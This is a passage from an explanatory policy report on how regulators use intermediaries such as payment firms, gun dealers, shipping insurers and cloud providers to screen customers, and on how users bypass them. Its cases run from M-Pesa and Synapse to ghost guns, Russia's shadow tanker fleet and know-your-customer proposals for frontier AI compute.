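Safaricom had no banking licence, and Kenya had no specific law for this kind of service. The Central Bank of Kenya reviewed the plan and sent a letter of no objection, with conditions, rather than making Safaricom wait for a law. Safaricom had to keep customers' money in a trust at a commercial bank and could not lend it. Agents checked identity documents, and the service limited how much customers could hold and send.

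After banks complained about the competition, the finance ministry asked for a review in late 2008, and M-Pesa was allowed to continue after it. Parliament did not pass a National Payment System Act until 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014, seven years after M-Pesa launched.

The bank that holds the trust money sees only a pooled balance, as in the app example. Even so, M-Pesa probably increased the share of Kenya's payments that leave a record, because much of its business came from cash that banks had never handled. Before M-Pesa, many people sent money to their families by giving cash to a relative or a bus driver, which left no record. Safaricom, the new intermediary, now has a phone number, a registered name, an amount and a time for each transfer.

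Kenya's approach also depended on circumstances that other countries may not share. One large, well-known company, Safaricom, ran most of the market, so the central bank could supervise it closely without a full rulebook. Sending the same letter to fifty small start-ups would have been much riskier. But many Kenyans now rely on Safaricom, and a serious failure there could stop much of the country's everyday trade.

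### Licences in Europe

The European Union created general licences for payment firms instead of negotiating with each one. A 2000 directive introduced a licence for e-money institutions, which issue stored electronic money, and the EU replaced that directive in 2009. A 2007 directive introduced a licence for payment institutions, which carry out payments but do not issue e-money.

An e-money institution needs at least 350,000 euros of initial capital, and a payment institution needs between 20,000 and 125,000 euros, depending on what it does. Both must protect customers' money, usually by keeping it separate from their own in a bank account or safe investments. They must also identify customers and report suspicious activity under the EU's anti-money-laundering rules. In the app example, the app itself would therefore have to look into the customer who passed on $2,500.

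A payment firm licensed in one EU country can operate in all of them, which saves it from applying 27 times but also lets a weak firm choose a lenient supervisor. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, reported in 2023 that payment institutions generally did not manage money-laundering risk well enough and that supervision differed between countries. Authorities still have to inspect the firms that licensing brings under their supervision.

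Payment firms can also depend on each other in ways that customers don't see. When the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, the British regulator froze the activities of its UK e-money subsidiary. Several apps used that subsidiary to hold money and issue cards, so their customers, many of whom had probably never heard of Wirecard, lost access to their money for a few days.

### Money transmitters in the United States

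The United States has no national licence for these firms. A company that moves money for customers is usually a money transmitter and needs a licence from nearly every state where it does business. States generally require it to hold safe assets that match what it owes its customers. It must also register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more. Payments that move from banks to money transmitters are therefore still subject to reporting, at a lower threshold than the $5,000 that applies to banks.

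State regulators can also cooperate. In July 2026, Block, which owns Cash App, agreed to pay $45 million to settle allegations from 46 states that it had misled customers about the app's safety, according to PYMNTS's *Block Pays $45 Million to Settle 46-State Probe Into Cash App Fraud* (2026).

Some firms allegedly ignore the licensing rules. In September 2026, the Justice Department seized $84 million from Capstone, a Montana payments business that it alleged was unlicensed, according to PYMNTS's *Justice Department Seizes $84 Million From Payments Firm Capstone* (2026). The money was in bank accounts, which made it much easier to seize than cryptocurrency in a self-custody wallet.

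The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried to add regular federal inspections. In November 2024, it issued a rule that let it examine non-bank payment apps that handle at least 50 million consumer payments a year. It expected the rule to cover seven companies with about 98% of the transactions in this market, so seven teams of examiners could have supervised almost all of it.

Congress repealed the rule in May 2025. It used the same procedure as for the tax rule on crypto front ends, so the CFPB cannot issue a similar rule without a new law. The repeal removed a way to find problems at large apps before customers complained or lost money. The apps must still identify customers and report suspicious activity, because those duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act, and the CFPB can still sue over violations of consumer law.

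### Synapse and the missing ledger

Synapse Financial Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. Its software connected savings and payment apps to banks, so savers dealt with an app, which dealt with Synapse, which dealt with a bank. The court-appointed trustee, McWilliams (2024), reports in *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee’s Initial Status Report* that Synapse had opened accounts at four banks for about 100 apps.

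The arrangement was hard to follow even while Synapse was running. One bank might receive a saver's deposits while another paid out her withdrawals. Synapse also moved many customers to a brokerage subsidiary, which transferred about $650 million from Evolve Bank & Trust to other banks. Synapse and the subsidiary shared one ledger database.

In May 2024, Evolve said it had lost access to Synapse's computer system and froze customers' accounts. Synapse then ran out of money and dismissed all its staff, including everyone who understood the ledger. McWilliams wanted outside accountants to reconstruct the records but couldn't afford them, so she asked the four banks to do it together.

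The banks gave her different accounts of their responsibilities:

- Evolve said it had only processed payments for the brokerage accounts and could not reconcile them.
- Lineage Bank said it had never kept accounts for the apps' customers or made agreements with them.
- AMG National Trust held money for the brokerage, which was the official custodian and recorded every customer's transactions.

Each bank may have described its own contracts correctly, but none had a complete and reliable list of who owned the money, and the company whose ledger they needed had no employees.

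By 6 June, the banks had found about $180 million in cash, while the records showed that customers were owed about $265 million. McWilliams did not know what had caused the gap of about $85 million. AMG had asked the apps to confirm their customers' balances, and nearly all did. This helped determine who was owed what, but it compared one list of debts with another, so it could not show whether the money was still there.

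Later estimates put the shortfall at $65 million to $95 million. The banks returned most of the money they held, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*, but some savers received almost nothing. Evolve told one man in Arizona that it had $0.69 of the roughly $30,100 he had deposited through the app Yotta, according to The Reynolds Center's *The human cost of Synapse’s collapse* (2025). Yotta had told him that the FDIC insured his money, but FDIC insurance pays out when a bank fails, and none of these banks had failed.

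The CFPB alleged that Synapse had failed to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure those records matched the banks'. The court entered a settlement in September 2025 with a civil penalty of $1, which gave the victims access to compensation from a fund of penalties from other cases, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*. The agency then allocated $46.2 million to them, as Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Allocates $46M to Victims of Synapse Fintech Collapse* reported. That amount is well below the lowest estimate of the shortfall in the bankruptcy case.

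There had been warnings. Lineage said that in autumn 2023 it found about $60 million of customers' money in a reserve account meant to secure Synapse's own obligations. That year, Synapse's audit committee hired the consultancy Kroll to audit and reconcile the ledgers. According to American Banker, Travis Hill, then vice chairman of the FDIC, said the problems could have come to light much sooner if the banks had kept better records and reconciled them often.

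### Giving the bank its customer list back

In September 2024, the FDIC proposed a rule to prevent another case like Synapse. A bank with pooled accounts that customers can use for payments would have to record each owner and their balance, and check every day that the balances added up to the money in the account. If another company kept the records, the bank would need direct and continuous access to them, even after that company went bankrupt.

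The FDIC estimated that the rule would affect between 600 and 1,100 banks. It assumed that each bank and its partners would spend 2,200 hours complying in the first year and 1,100 hours in each later year. At $100 an hour, this comes to $220,000 per bank in the first year and $110,000 a year after that. For 1,100 banks, the totals are about $250 million and $120 million. These figures are rough because the FDIC had no data on the actual cost of compliance. It expected small banks to bear a larger burden relative to their size, and Hill wanted the rule to apply only above a minimum threshold.

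Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, said the rule would also strengthen compliance with anti-money-laundering law, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposes Rule to Strengthen Banks' Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts*. The rule would help with identification, because a bank could search its own records for a suspect's name, but it would help much less with monitoring. In the app example, the customer who received $2,500 and sent it on within an hour would have the same balance in the evening as in the morning, so a daily list of balances would match perfectly and show nothing unusual.

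By March 2025, the FDIC had withdrawn several other proposals but had neither withdrawn this one nor said what it would do with it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025).

### Payment accounts at the Federal Reserve

Most non-bank payment firms in the United States still need a sponsor bank because they cannot settle payments directly at the Federal Reserve. They pay fees to the bank and often duplicate its record-keeping and compliance work, according to FTI Consulting's *How “Skinny Accounts” Could Provide a Boost to the U.S. Financial System* (2026). An account at the Federal Reserve could remove these costs, but it would also remove the sponsor bank, which may be the only other firm that asks what the payment company is doing.

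Other countries have already made this change. The Bank of England let the money transfer company TransferWise, now Wise, settle directly in 2018.

The Federal Reserve proposed a more limited version in May 2026, often called a "skinny" master account. Applicants would usually get a decision within 90 days, and holders could settle payments through some of the Federal Reserve's systems. The account would pay no interest, have a maximum balance and offer no emergency loans or overdrafts. It would also exclude the automated clearinghouse, the system behind most US payroll deposits and many bill payments, according to Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026). Firms would still need a bank to offer those services.

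The proposal would not make ordinary payment apps eligible. Applicants would still need a bank charter or another status that the law already accepts (Mayer Brown, 2026). In a separate executive order, the president has asked the Federal Reserve to consider access for currently ineligible non-bank firms, according to KPMG.

The main argument against the new account is that its screening would be too weak. The proposal adds no anti-money-laundering duties for account holders, although the Federal Reserve could ask them to show that they comply with existing ones. Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal because he thought it lacked strong enough safeguards against money laundering and terrorist financing. His concern seems reasonable for firms with little other supervision. But a sponsor bank that sees only a pooled account may not add much protection either, as the Synapse case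 suggests.

In August 2026, the account was still a proposal. The comment period had closed on 27 July, and Governor Christopher Waller had been aiming for a final rule by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve had encouraged its regional banks to pause decisions on applicants without federal deposit insurance or federal supervision. In March, it had given one such firm, the crypto exchange Kraken, a limited account for a 12-month trial.

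### Licensing the firm or routing its payments

Governments have mainly used two fixes. They can license the new firm and require it to do the bank's screening, or they can require its payments to go through a hub where officials can see them. China did both, because licensing had not let the central bank see payments across the whole system.

| | Licensing the firm | Routing payments through a hub |
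|---|---|---|
| **What officials gain** | A firm that must identify customers and report suspicions | A record of payments that does not depend on the firm |
| **What it needs** | A legal category that fits the firm, and inspectors who check its records | Power over both payment firms and banks, and a system that can carry the volume |
| **Main costs** | Compliance work at every firm and supervision by one or more agencies | Building and running the hub, less privacy, and a single point of failure |
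| **What it misses** | Unlicensed firms, and bad records that inspectors don't find | Payments that stay on a firm's own ledger |

Licensing is easier to start because a government can begin with the largest firms, as the CFPB tried to do, and doesn't have to build anything. Licensing also leaves the detailed records with the firm. This is better for privacy, but officials usually see the records only after the firm reports something or they ask, and a licence doesn't correct records that are wrong.

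A hub gives officials a second record of payments to check against the first. It is harder to introduce in a country with thousands of banks and several competing payment systems, and harder still where the public does not want the state to hold such a record. Somebody also still has to review the payments and decide which ones are suspicious, and a hub that carries trillions of yuan will produce many false alarms.

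Both repairs rely on the new firm's need for something that regulators control. Alipay had to accept NetsUnion because its customers wanted to move money to and from their banks. If most customers were paid in Alipay balances, spent them at shops that accepted them and never withdrew anything, very few payments would pass through NetsUnion, and the central bank would have to rely on Alipay's licence. When two people pay each other in banknotes or from self-custody wallets, there is no payment firm to license and nothing passes through NetsUnion.

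## Home-made firearms and Russia's tanker fleet: two physical cases

Once companies began to sell gun kits, Americans could get around licensed dealers for a few hundred dollars each. Russia bought billions of dollars' worth of tankers to do without Western shipping services. The need for physical goods did not prevent bypass in either case, though it ought to make bypass slower and easier to stop than moving money out of a bank or an exchange, which costs almost nothing.

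### How gun kits bypassed licensed dealers

The Gun Control Act of 1968 turned American gun dealers into intermediaries. As the Supreme Court explained in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a dealer must hold a federal licence, keep sales records and run a background check before handing over a gun. The check can stop a sale. Manufacturers and importers must also mark each gun with a serial number, which helps only after a crime, when police can use it to trace the gun to a buyer.

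In 1968, few people could make a reliable gun at home because the machinery, materials and designs cost too much. Reinforced plastics and 3D printing changed that, and companies began to sell kits of gun parts, some of them nearly complete. In a government test, a person used a popular kit they had never seen before to make a working pistol in 21 minutes. In terms of the haulage model, the fixed cost of leaving had fallen sharply.

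Sellers argued that they needed no licence because a kit was not yet a firearm, and they ran no checks on buyers. The California Department of Justice's *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* describes companies that shipped kits to buyers, including minors, who had never shown identification. Police call the finished weapons "ghost guns" because they usually have no serial number to trace.

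Buyers finished these guns at home but still relied on a company for the parts, and that company was often Polymer80. It made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021, according to The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence.

### The 2022 rule and the Supreme Court

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) extended the dealer rules to kits in August 2022. Its rule treats a kit as a firearm if the maker designed it to become a working gun or the buyer can "readily" turn it into one. To judge this second test, ATF considers the time, skill and equipment the work takes and whether the buyer can get any missing parts. The rule also covers partly finished frames and receivers, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism, but not raw material, such as a block of metal that nobody could yet identify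 as part of a weapon.

Under the rule, anyone who may legally own a gun can still buy a kit and finish it at home, but the seller must have a licence, run a background check, keep a record and mark the parts with a serial number.

Gun makers and hobbyists sued before ATF could enforce the rule. A federal court in Texas struck it down in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals largely agreed because, in its view, the Act never covers kits, however easy they are to assemble. The Supreme Court reversed 7-2 in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often use a word like "weapon" for an unfinished object when its purpose is clear. The Act also expressly covers starter guns, which take some work to convert to fire bullets, and the 21-minute kit took no more time or skill to assemble.

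The decision was narrow. The plaintiffs had argued that ATF could not regulate any kits, so the government only had to show that the Act covered some of them. The Court accepted that other kits might be too incomplete for the Act to cover and left those cases for later.

ATF had an easier task than the Treasury had with Tornado Cash, because the 1968 Act already covered items that people can readily convert into guns. Whether an agency can extend a rule to cover a new way of bypassing it may depend on how broadly Congress worded the underlying law decades earlier.

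### Recovered guns before and after the rule

Two official series count these guns. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* covers the whole country up to 2023. Its total includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) runs to 2025.

| Year | US: home-made guns and devices | Of which conversion devices | California: crime guns without a serial number | California: crime guns with one |
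|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 3,369 | 42,822 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 7,805 | 44,271 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 13,251 | 47,221 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 12,440 | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 10,603 | 46,978 |
| 2024 | – | – | 10,208 | 47,617 |
| 2025 | – | – | 8,877 | 46,288 |

The national total grew by 41% in 2022 and by only 1% in 2023, the first full year of the rule. But the total includes conversion devices, which are not guns and whose number doubled in 2023. Without them, the count fell from 24,308 in 2022 to 21,674 in 2023, or by about 11%. The actual fall may have been larger, because ATF thinks that part of the earlier rise came from police learning to recognise and report home-made guns, and this was still happening in 2023.

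California has the best evidence of a lasting decline. Police there recovered 33% fewer guns without serial numbers in 2025 than in 2021, while the number with serial numbers fell by only 2%. So a general drop in gun crime, or in police activity, is unlikely to explain the change. (Some guns without serial numbers are old, or somebody has filed the number off. California recorded about 1,000 a year in the early 2010s, before ghost guns became common.)

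It is much harder to tell how much of the decline the federal rule caused, because state laws and lawsuits targeted ghost guns at about the same time. California's own ghost gun laws mostly took effect in June 2022, two months before the rule, according to Piedmont Exedra's *New DOJ report shows ‘substantial progress’ in combatting ghost guns throughout state* (2024). Lawsuits and state bans also helped put Polymer80 out of business in 2024, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons* (2025).

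Comparing places gives only weak evidence of whether the rules worked. Between 2022 and 2023, recoveries of ghost guns fell by 8% in New York City and Philadelphia, and from 500 to 407 in Washington. Chicago is covered by the federal rule and by a law Illinois passed in 2022, but its police have recovered about 400 a year for several years, according to the Chicago Tribune's *CPD recovering a steady number of ghost guns* (2025). California's share of the national count fell from 55% in 2017–2021 to 39% in 2022–2023. Its laws may have worked better than the federal rule did elsewhere, or police in other states may have started to report more of these guns.

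The fall in Polymer80 guns is better evidence for the general approach, though here too the effect of the rule can't be separated from that of the lawsuits. Everytown (2025), which campaigns for stricter gun laws, collected police data from dozens of cities and found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which also supports gun control, told The Trace that a background check should not have hurt sales so much if most customers had been hobbyists who enjoyed the work, and concluded that many buyers had wanted to avoid the law. This fits what the haulage model predicts about customers with something to hide.

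### Guns that need no kit

The rule works through companies that sell kits, so it does little about people who print the main parts at home. Everytown reports that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by nearly 1,000% in five years across the 20 cities with data. The starting number was very low, so kits were still a much larger source. But in early 2025, officials and researchers told The Trace (2025) that progress against ghost guns was tenuous.

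Direct duties still apply to people who print guns. In 2021, investigators in Wisconsin searched the home of a convicted felon who was making guns in his basement and trading some for drugs. Federal law barred him from having a gun, however he got it, and a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison. But investigators had to find him first, and no dealer or kit seller could have turned him away.

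The rule may not last. In April 2026, the government told the Texas court that ATF planned to amend it, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026). The trade site AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) described this as the latest of several reversals. ATF was less definite in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, updated in May, which described a continuing legal review and a proposal only if the review found that changes were needed.

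In 2026 the same Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, again ruled against the federal rule, holding that it violates the Second Amendment and is too vague to follow, according to CAT Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court had decided only what the 1968 Act allows, not whether the rule is constitutional. O'Connor's injunction protects members of the Second Amendment Foundation, one of the two remaining plaintiffs, so the rule appears to remain in force for everyone else for now. At least 17 states and the District of Columbia have their own laws on home-made guns, and those would remain if the federal rule fell.

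### How the oil price cap was supposed to work

In December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping, insuring or financing seaborne Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. They wanted Russia to earn less from its oil but keep exporting it, because a sudden loss of supply would have raised prices everywhere. The EU also stopped buying most Russian crude.

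The coalition could not give orders to Russian sellers or to refiners in India and China, so it relied on intermediaries. Insurers looked especially useful because the International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of mutual insurers based mostly in the West, covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liabilities such as oil spills.

Most of these companies do not normally know what a cargo sold for. The coalition therefore let them rely on attestations, signed statements that the price was at or below the cap. Suppose an Indian refiner buys Russian crude for $58 a barrel and a Greek shipowner carries it:

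1. The trader who arranges the sale knows the price and keeps the contract or invoice.
2. A bank that finances the cargo asks for those documents. If it cannot get them, it asks its customer for an attestation.
3. The shipowner gets an attestation from the company that hires the ship.
4. The insurer gets one from the shipowner.
5. Each company keeps its records for five years. If the price turns out to be false, a company that relied on an attestation in good faith is not liable. A company that cannot get the required evidence has to refuse the business.

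The insurer is the company most able to stop the voyage, but it has the weakest evidence. It relies on an attestation from the shipowner, who relies on one from somebody else. At first, an insurer could accept one attestation for a whole year's policy. A seller could also invoice the oil at $59 and recover the rest through an inflated shipping charge. In December 2023, the coalition began to require attestations for each voyage and a breakdown of shipping and other costs on request.

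### Russia's own tankers

Better paperwork could not help with cargoes that used no Western company. Russian interests and their trading partners began buying second-hand tankers in 2022, often through companies that hid the real owner. Many of the ships were old, and European shipowners sold a good number of them. Russian insurers covered the ships, backed by a state-owned reinsurer. Buyers in India and China accepted this cover, although it is doubtful whether the insurers would pay in full for a large spill.

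The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated in October 2024 that Russia had spent about $10 billion on this "shadow fleet". It calculated that such tankers carried 2.4 million barrels of oil a day in June 2022 and 4.1 million in June 2024, when they carried about 89% of Russia's seaborne crude but only 38% of its refined products. The share of seaborne crude covered by the cap had therefore fallen to roughly 11% within 18 months of the cap taking effect.

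A large exporter can quickly recover even the $10 billion cost of these ageing ships. If avoiding the cap earned Russia an extra $10 on each of those 4.1 million barrels, it would gain $41 million a day and pay for the fleet in about eight months. The $10 is illustrative, and the calculation leaves out running costs. Russia could also keep using the ships or sell them afterwards.

When the price of Russian crude dropped below $60 in the spring of 2025, Greek tankers could legally carry it again, and many did. This raised coverage, but it did not mean that the cap had become more effective, because the returning ships were carrying oil that already sold below it. The EU and Britain then lowered their cap to $47.60 in September 2025, and the EU set it at $44.10 from February 2026. A lower cap further limits the price of cargoes that still use Western services, which gives their sellers more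 reason to stop using those services.

### Sanctions on individual ships

Governments also began to act against the tankers themselves. The United States sanctioned its first few in October 2023. In January 2025 it sanctioned another 183 vessels in one day, along with two large Russian insurers and two oil producers. By October 2025, the EU had banned 557 ships from its ports and from a wide range of services.

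A tanker is a good target for listing because it is large, has a permanent identification number and has to enter a port. Its owner can change its name and flag or switch off its tracking signal, but can't easily pass it off as another ship. A listing can also work where the price cap doesn't, because a refiner or port outside the coalition may refuse a listed ship for fear of losing access to American banks.

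Many ships on the American list stopped carrying Russian oil for months, and after January 2025 some loaded tankers waited at sea for a buyer. European listings generally had less effect, probably because they posed less of a threat to Asian buyers. Some listed ships later returned to service, and Russia moved cargoes to tankers not yet listed. Its export volumes held up fairly well through 2025, so the listings seem to have made the fleet more expensive to run without stopping it. That added cost is hard to estimate because oil prices fell in the same year and the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies in October.

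### Time, cost and the choice of repair

| | Home-made guns | Russia's tanker fleet |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of leaving** | A few hundred dollars per buyer | About $10 billion |
| **Time for one user to leave** | Under half an hour of work with the easiest kits | More than a year to assemble the fleet |
| **Time for bypass to become common** | About five years: from under 1% of California's crime guns in 2016 to over 18% in 2021 | About 18 months from the start of the cap |
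| **Main repair** | Treat kits as firearms | Sanction the ships |
| **What it misses** | Guns made without a kit | Ships not yet on a list, and buyers who accept listed ones |

Russia's move to its own tanker fleet happened faster than the spread of home-made guns, even though tankers cost more than gun kits. Thousands of separate buyers had to discover the kits, while Russia was a single large user with a lot of money at stake and could plan the whole move. The cost of tankers kept small exporters from copying Russia, but it did little to keep Russia using the regulated intermediaries.

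Widening a definition works best when a few companies sell the parts that everybody needs. One manufacturer had most of the market for gun kits, and ATF could put the old screening duties on kit sellers without searching anyone's home. The approach gets weaker as people learn to make the parts themselves.

Governments can act against the equipment without a cooperative seller, but they have to find each item and keep the list up to date. They also tend to start late. The EU did not require its shipowners to get approval for tanker sales to Russia, or to report sales to other countries outside the EU, until December 2023, a year after the cap began. By then, Russia had already bought much of its fleet, partly from companies the EU could have barred from selling.

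A developer that wants to train a frontier model in-house is closer to Russia's position than to a gun-kit buyer's. It needs a lot of expensive equipment before it can leave its cloud provider, and it has to buy the most important part, the chips, from a few companies. Governments could therefore see the move coming and attach conditions to the sale, but only before the chips are delivered.

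## What cloud providers are asked to screen

A developer that rents its chips needs its cloud provider's cooperation throughout a training run. The provider knows how many chips the developer is using, bills it and can cut it off. Since 2023, researchers have argued that governments should use this position much as they use a bank's. The US government has since drafted two sets of rules that rely on it, one of which never took effect. The other has been in force since 19 November 2026 and covers far fewer customers than the researchers had in mind, but treats them much more strictly.

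### Screening above a compute threshold

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is an early and detailed proposal for screening cloud customers. At the time, export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but not from renting them, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim thought a complete ban on Chinese customers would be a mistake, because it would take business from American providers and push China to build its own capacity. Renting also gives the US government more control than selling, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while the government can't recall a chip that has left the country.

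Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would screen only customers that used enough computing power to train a frontier model, which would exempt most customers. They suggested initially setting the threshold at about the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a customer of that size could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly. It might lower the threshold because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, or raise it if society got better at managing the risks.

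Above the threshold, a provider would do roughly what a bank does for the furniture importer:

- identify the company, its directors and anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control, and check their details against government registries;
- ask what the computing power is for, and whether the customer will rent any of it to others;
- watch for changes, such as a sudden increase in use;
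- report customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government;
- refuse service where the law requires it, and keep records of approvals and refusals.

The profile could include companies under export restrictions, customers whose funding is unclear, and customers that ask for much more computing power than the leading models need.

A provider can estimate a customer's total computation without seeing its program, because it already bills by the chip-hour. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a customer rents 10,000 H100s. Each chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed the customer would reach the threshold in about 117 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come after roughly two and three months. If the customer reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider cuts it off.

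The real figure would be less certain, because chips rarely work at full speed during training. If these averaged 40% of full speed, the customer would have done only 4 × 10^25 operations by day 117. Some of those operations would have gone into experiments, since a developer may use two to four times as much computation as the training run requires. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, though, because most customers use far less than the threshold and frontier developers use far more. Customers that want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with sales staff first, so the provider should know about a large order before training starts.

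A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several accounts, much as the importer deposited $9,500 at a time. Providers already look for customers that pose as several people, but if the accounts are with different providers, those providers would have to share customer information, which antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest legal protection for such exchanges, or a cryptographic method that finds the names on both providers' customer lists without revealing the others. Splitting also has a technical disadvantage, because developers prefer to train on one large cluster with very fast connections between the chips.

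The government would also have to make sure that providers actually screened their customers. Between 1972 and 1985, nobody enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and banks mostly neglected them. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers became more evasive.

### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Egan and Heim developed the idea with six co-authors in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives providers four roles:

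- **Securer:** protect the developer's models and data from thieves.
- **Record keeper:** keep high-level records of who used how much computing power.
- **Verifier:** check customers' identities and some of what they say about their work, such as whether they have reported a training run that the law requires them to report.
- **Enforcer:** limit or cut off customers that break the rules.

Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. The roles build on each other, since a provider can't enforce a licensing rule without checking who has a licence. Security differs a little from the other three roles because it protects the customer instead of policing it. Most providers have commercial reasons to offer it anyway, so a legal duty may add less there.

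### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Much of what a provider would need is already in its contracts, bills and equipment logs.

| Information | What the provider can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | The company's legal name, directors and declared owners | Who stands behind a shell company |
| Payments | Who pays the bill, and from which account | Where that money came from |
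| Chips and hours | The most computation the customer could have done | How hard the chips worked, and on what |
| Network layout and traffic | Whether many chips are working together | What data they are exchanging |
| Electricity use | When the chips are busy | Which program keeps them busy |

Network and power data could help a provider recognise training. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and share their results after each step, so they tend to send data in regular bursts, and their power use rises and falls together. Chips used for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' questions, usually work in smaller groups and are busiest when users are awake. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that providers could probably develop ways to detect a frontier training run from billing records and basic technical data.

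"Probably" matters here because training and inference can look alike. A company that uses a model to process millions of documents overnight may keep its chips as busy as a training run would. Developers also train models by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, so one cluster may alternate between inference and training. A customer could also change its traffic to hide a training run, and the paper lists resistance to such evasion among the problems that still need work.

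Without the customer's code and data, a provider can't tell what kind of data the developer used for training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The size of a training run doesn't show what the finished model can do, either. The provider can ask, but it would have trouble checking the answer. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which protects a customer's data even from the provider while the chips are processing it, though the provider could still count the chip-hours.

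A cloud provider can easily tell the government that a company is using a lot of computing power, but it is much harder for the provider to tell why. A bank has a similar problem with the importer's deposits, but it can usually compare them with the ordinary accounts of many similar businesses. A cloud provider has very few frontier developers to compare, and an unusual training run may just be testing a new idea.

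### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The first attempt to turn some of this into law began in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had rented American servers to attack American targets. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the department to also make providers report foreign customers that trained powerful AI models. On 29 January 2024, the department published a proposed rule to carry out both orders.

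It had three main parts:

1. Providers would run a customer identification programme. They would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and identify its beneficial owners. They would have to ask American customers some questions too, if only to establish that they were American.
2. A provider that knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would report it within 15 days. Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. The report would cover the customer, the expected amount of computation, the dates of the training run and how the customer protected the model from theft.
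3. Providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran identification programmes too, and stop supplying resellers that did not.

The duty on resellers was meant to stop foreign developers from avoiding the checks by renting through a reseller. If an American provider sells capacity in bulk to a company in another country, which rents it to fifty others, the provider sees one large customer, much as a bank sees one pooled account for all of a payment app's users.

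The proposal differed from Egan and Heim's scheme in two ways. It set no compute threshold for identifying customers, so providers would have had to identify even a foreigner who rented one small server. It also covered only foreign customers, so an American company could have trained a model of any size without its provider reporting it.

The Commerce Department took comments until 29 April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before President Biden left office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports, but his own 2021 order still supported customer identification. The department appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposal since then, so it does not bind any provider.

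### Privacy objections and the replies to them

Customers have good reasons to dislike this screening. A developer's code and data are among its most valuable secrets, and cloud providers compete partly by promising not to look at them. Even the number of chips and the dates of a training run could help a rival guess when a new model will appear. Some of the largest providers develop AI models themselves, so a customer may have to explain its plans to a competitor. Egan and Heim cite the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over access to a locked iPhone as a warning of how strongly the industry and the public might react.

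Egan and Heim also warn that if the United States alone requires screening, customers who value privacy may move to providers in countries with weaker rules. Those customers would bypass the rule by using suppliers it does not cover, which is the main reason Egan and Heim want other governments to adopt the same scheme.

To address the concern about secrets, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that a provider use only information it already has for billing and for setting up the machines. The provider would not read anyone's code or data, and only a handful of customers would reach the threshold. If the government needed to know more, the paper suggests that confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove one fact about its training run without revealing the rest.

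These replies work well for identity checks and chip counts, but less well for finding out what a customer is doing. The more a provider relies on traffic patterns and follow-up questions, the more it learns about a developer's methods, and the tools that might avoid this still need research. The replies also work only for a scheme with a high threshold. The 2024 proposal would have made providers collect personal details from every foreign customer, almost none of whom would train a large model.

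### The remote access rule

While that proposal was pending, Chinese companies kept renting chips. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export the most advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips will be used. But the rules did not clearly cover data centres in other countries that bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and National Law Review (2026) links this partly to data centres built to serve China.

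The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, addressed the practice in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November. This is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Among other things, it requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers in those five countries do not need the licence, but their suppliers must report to the department every month.

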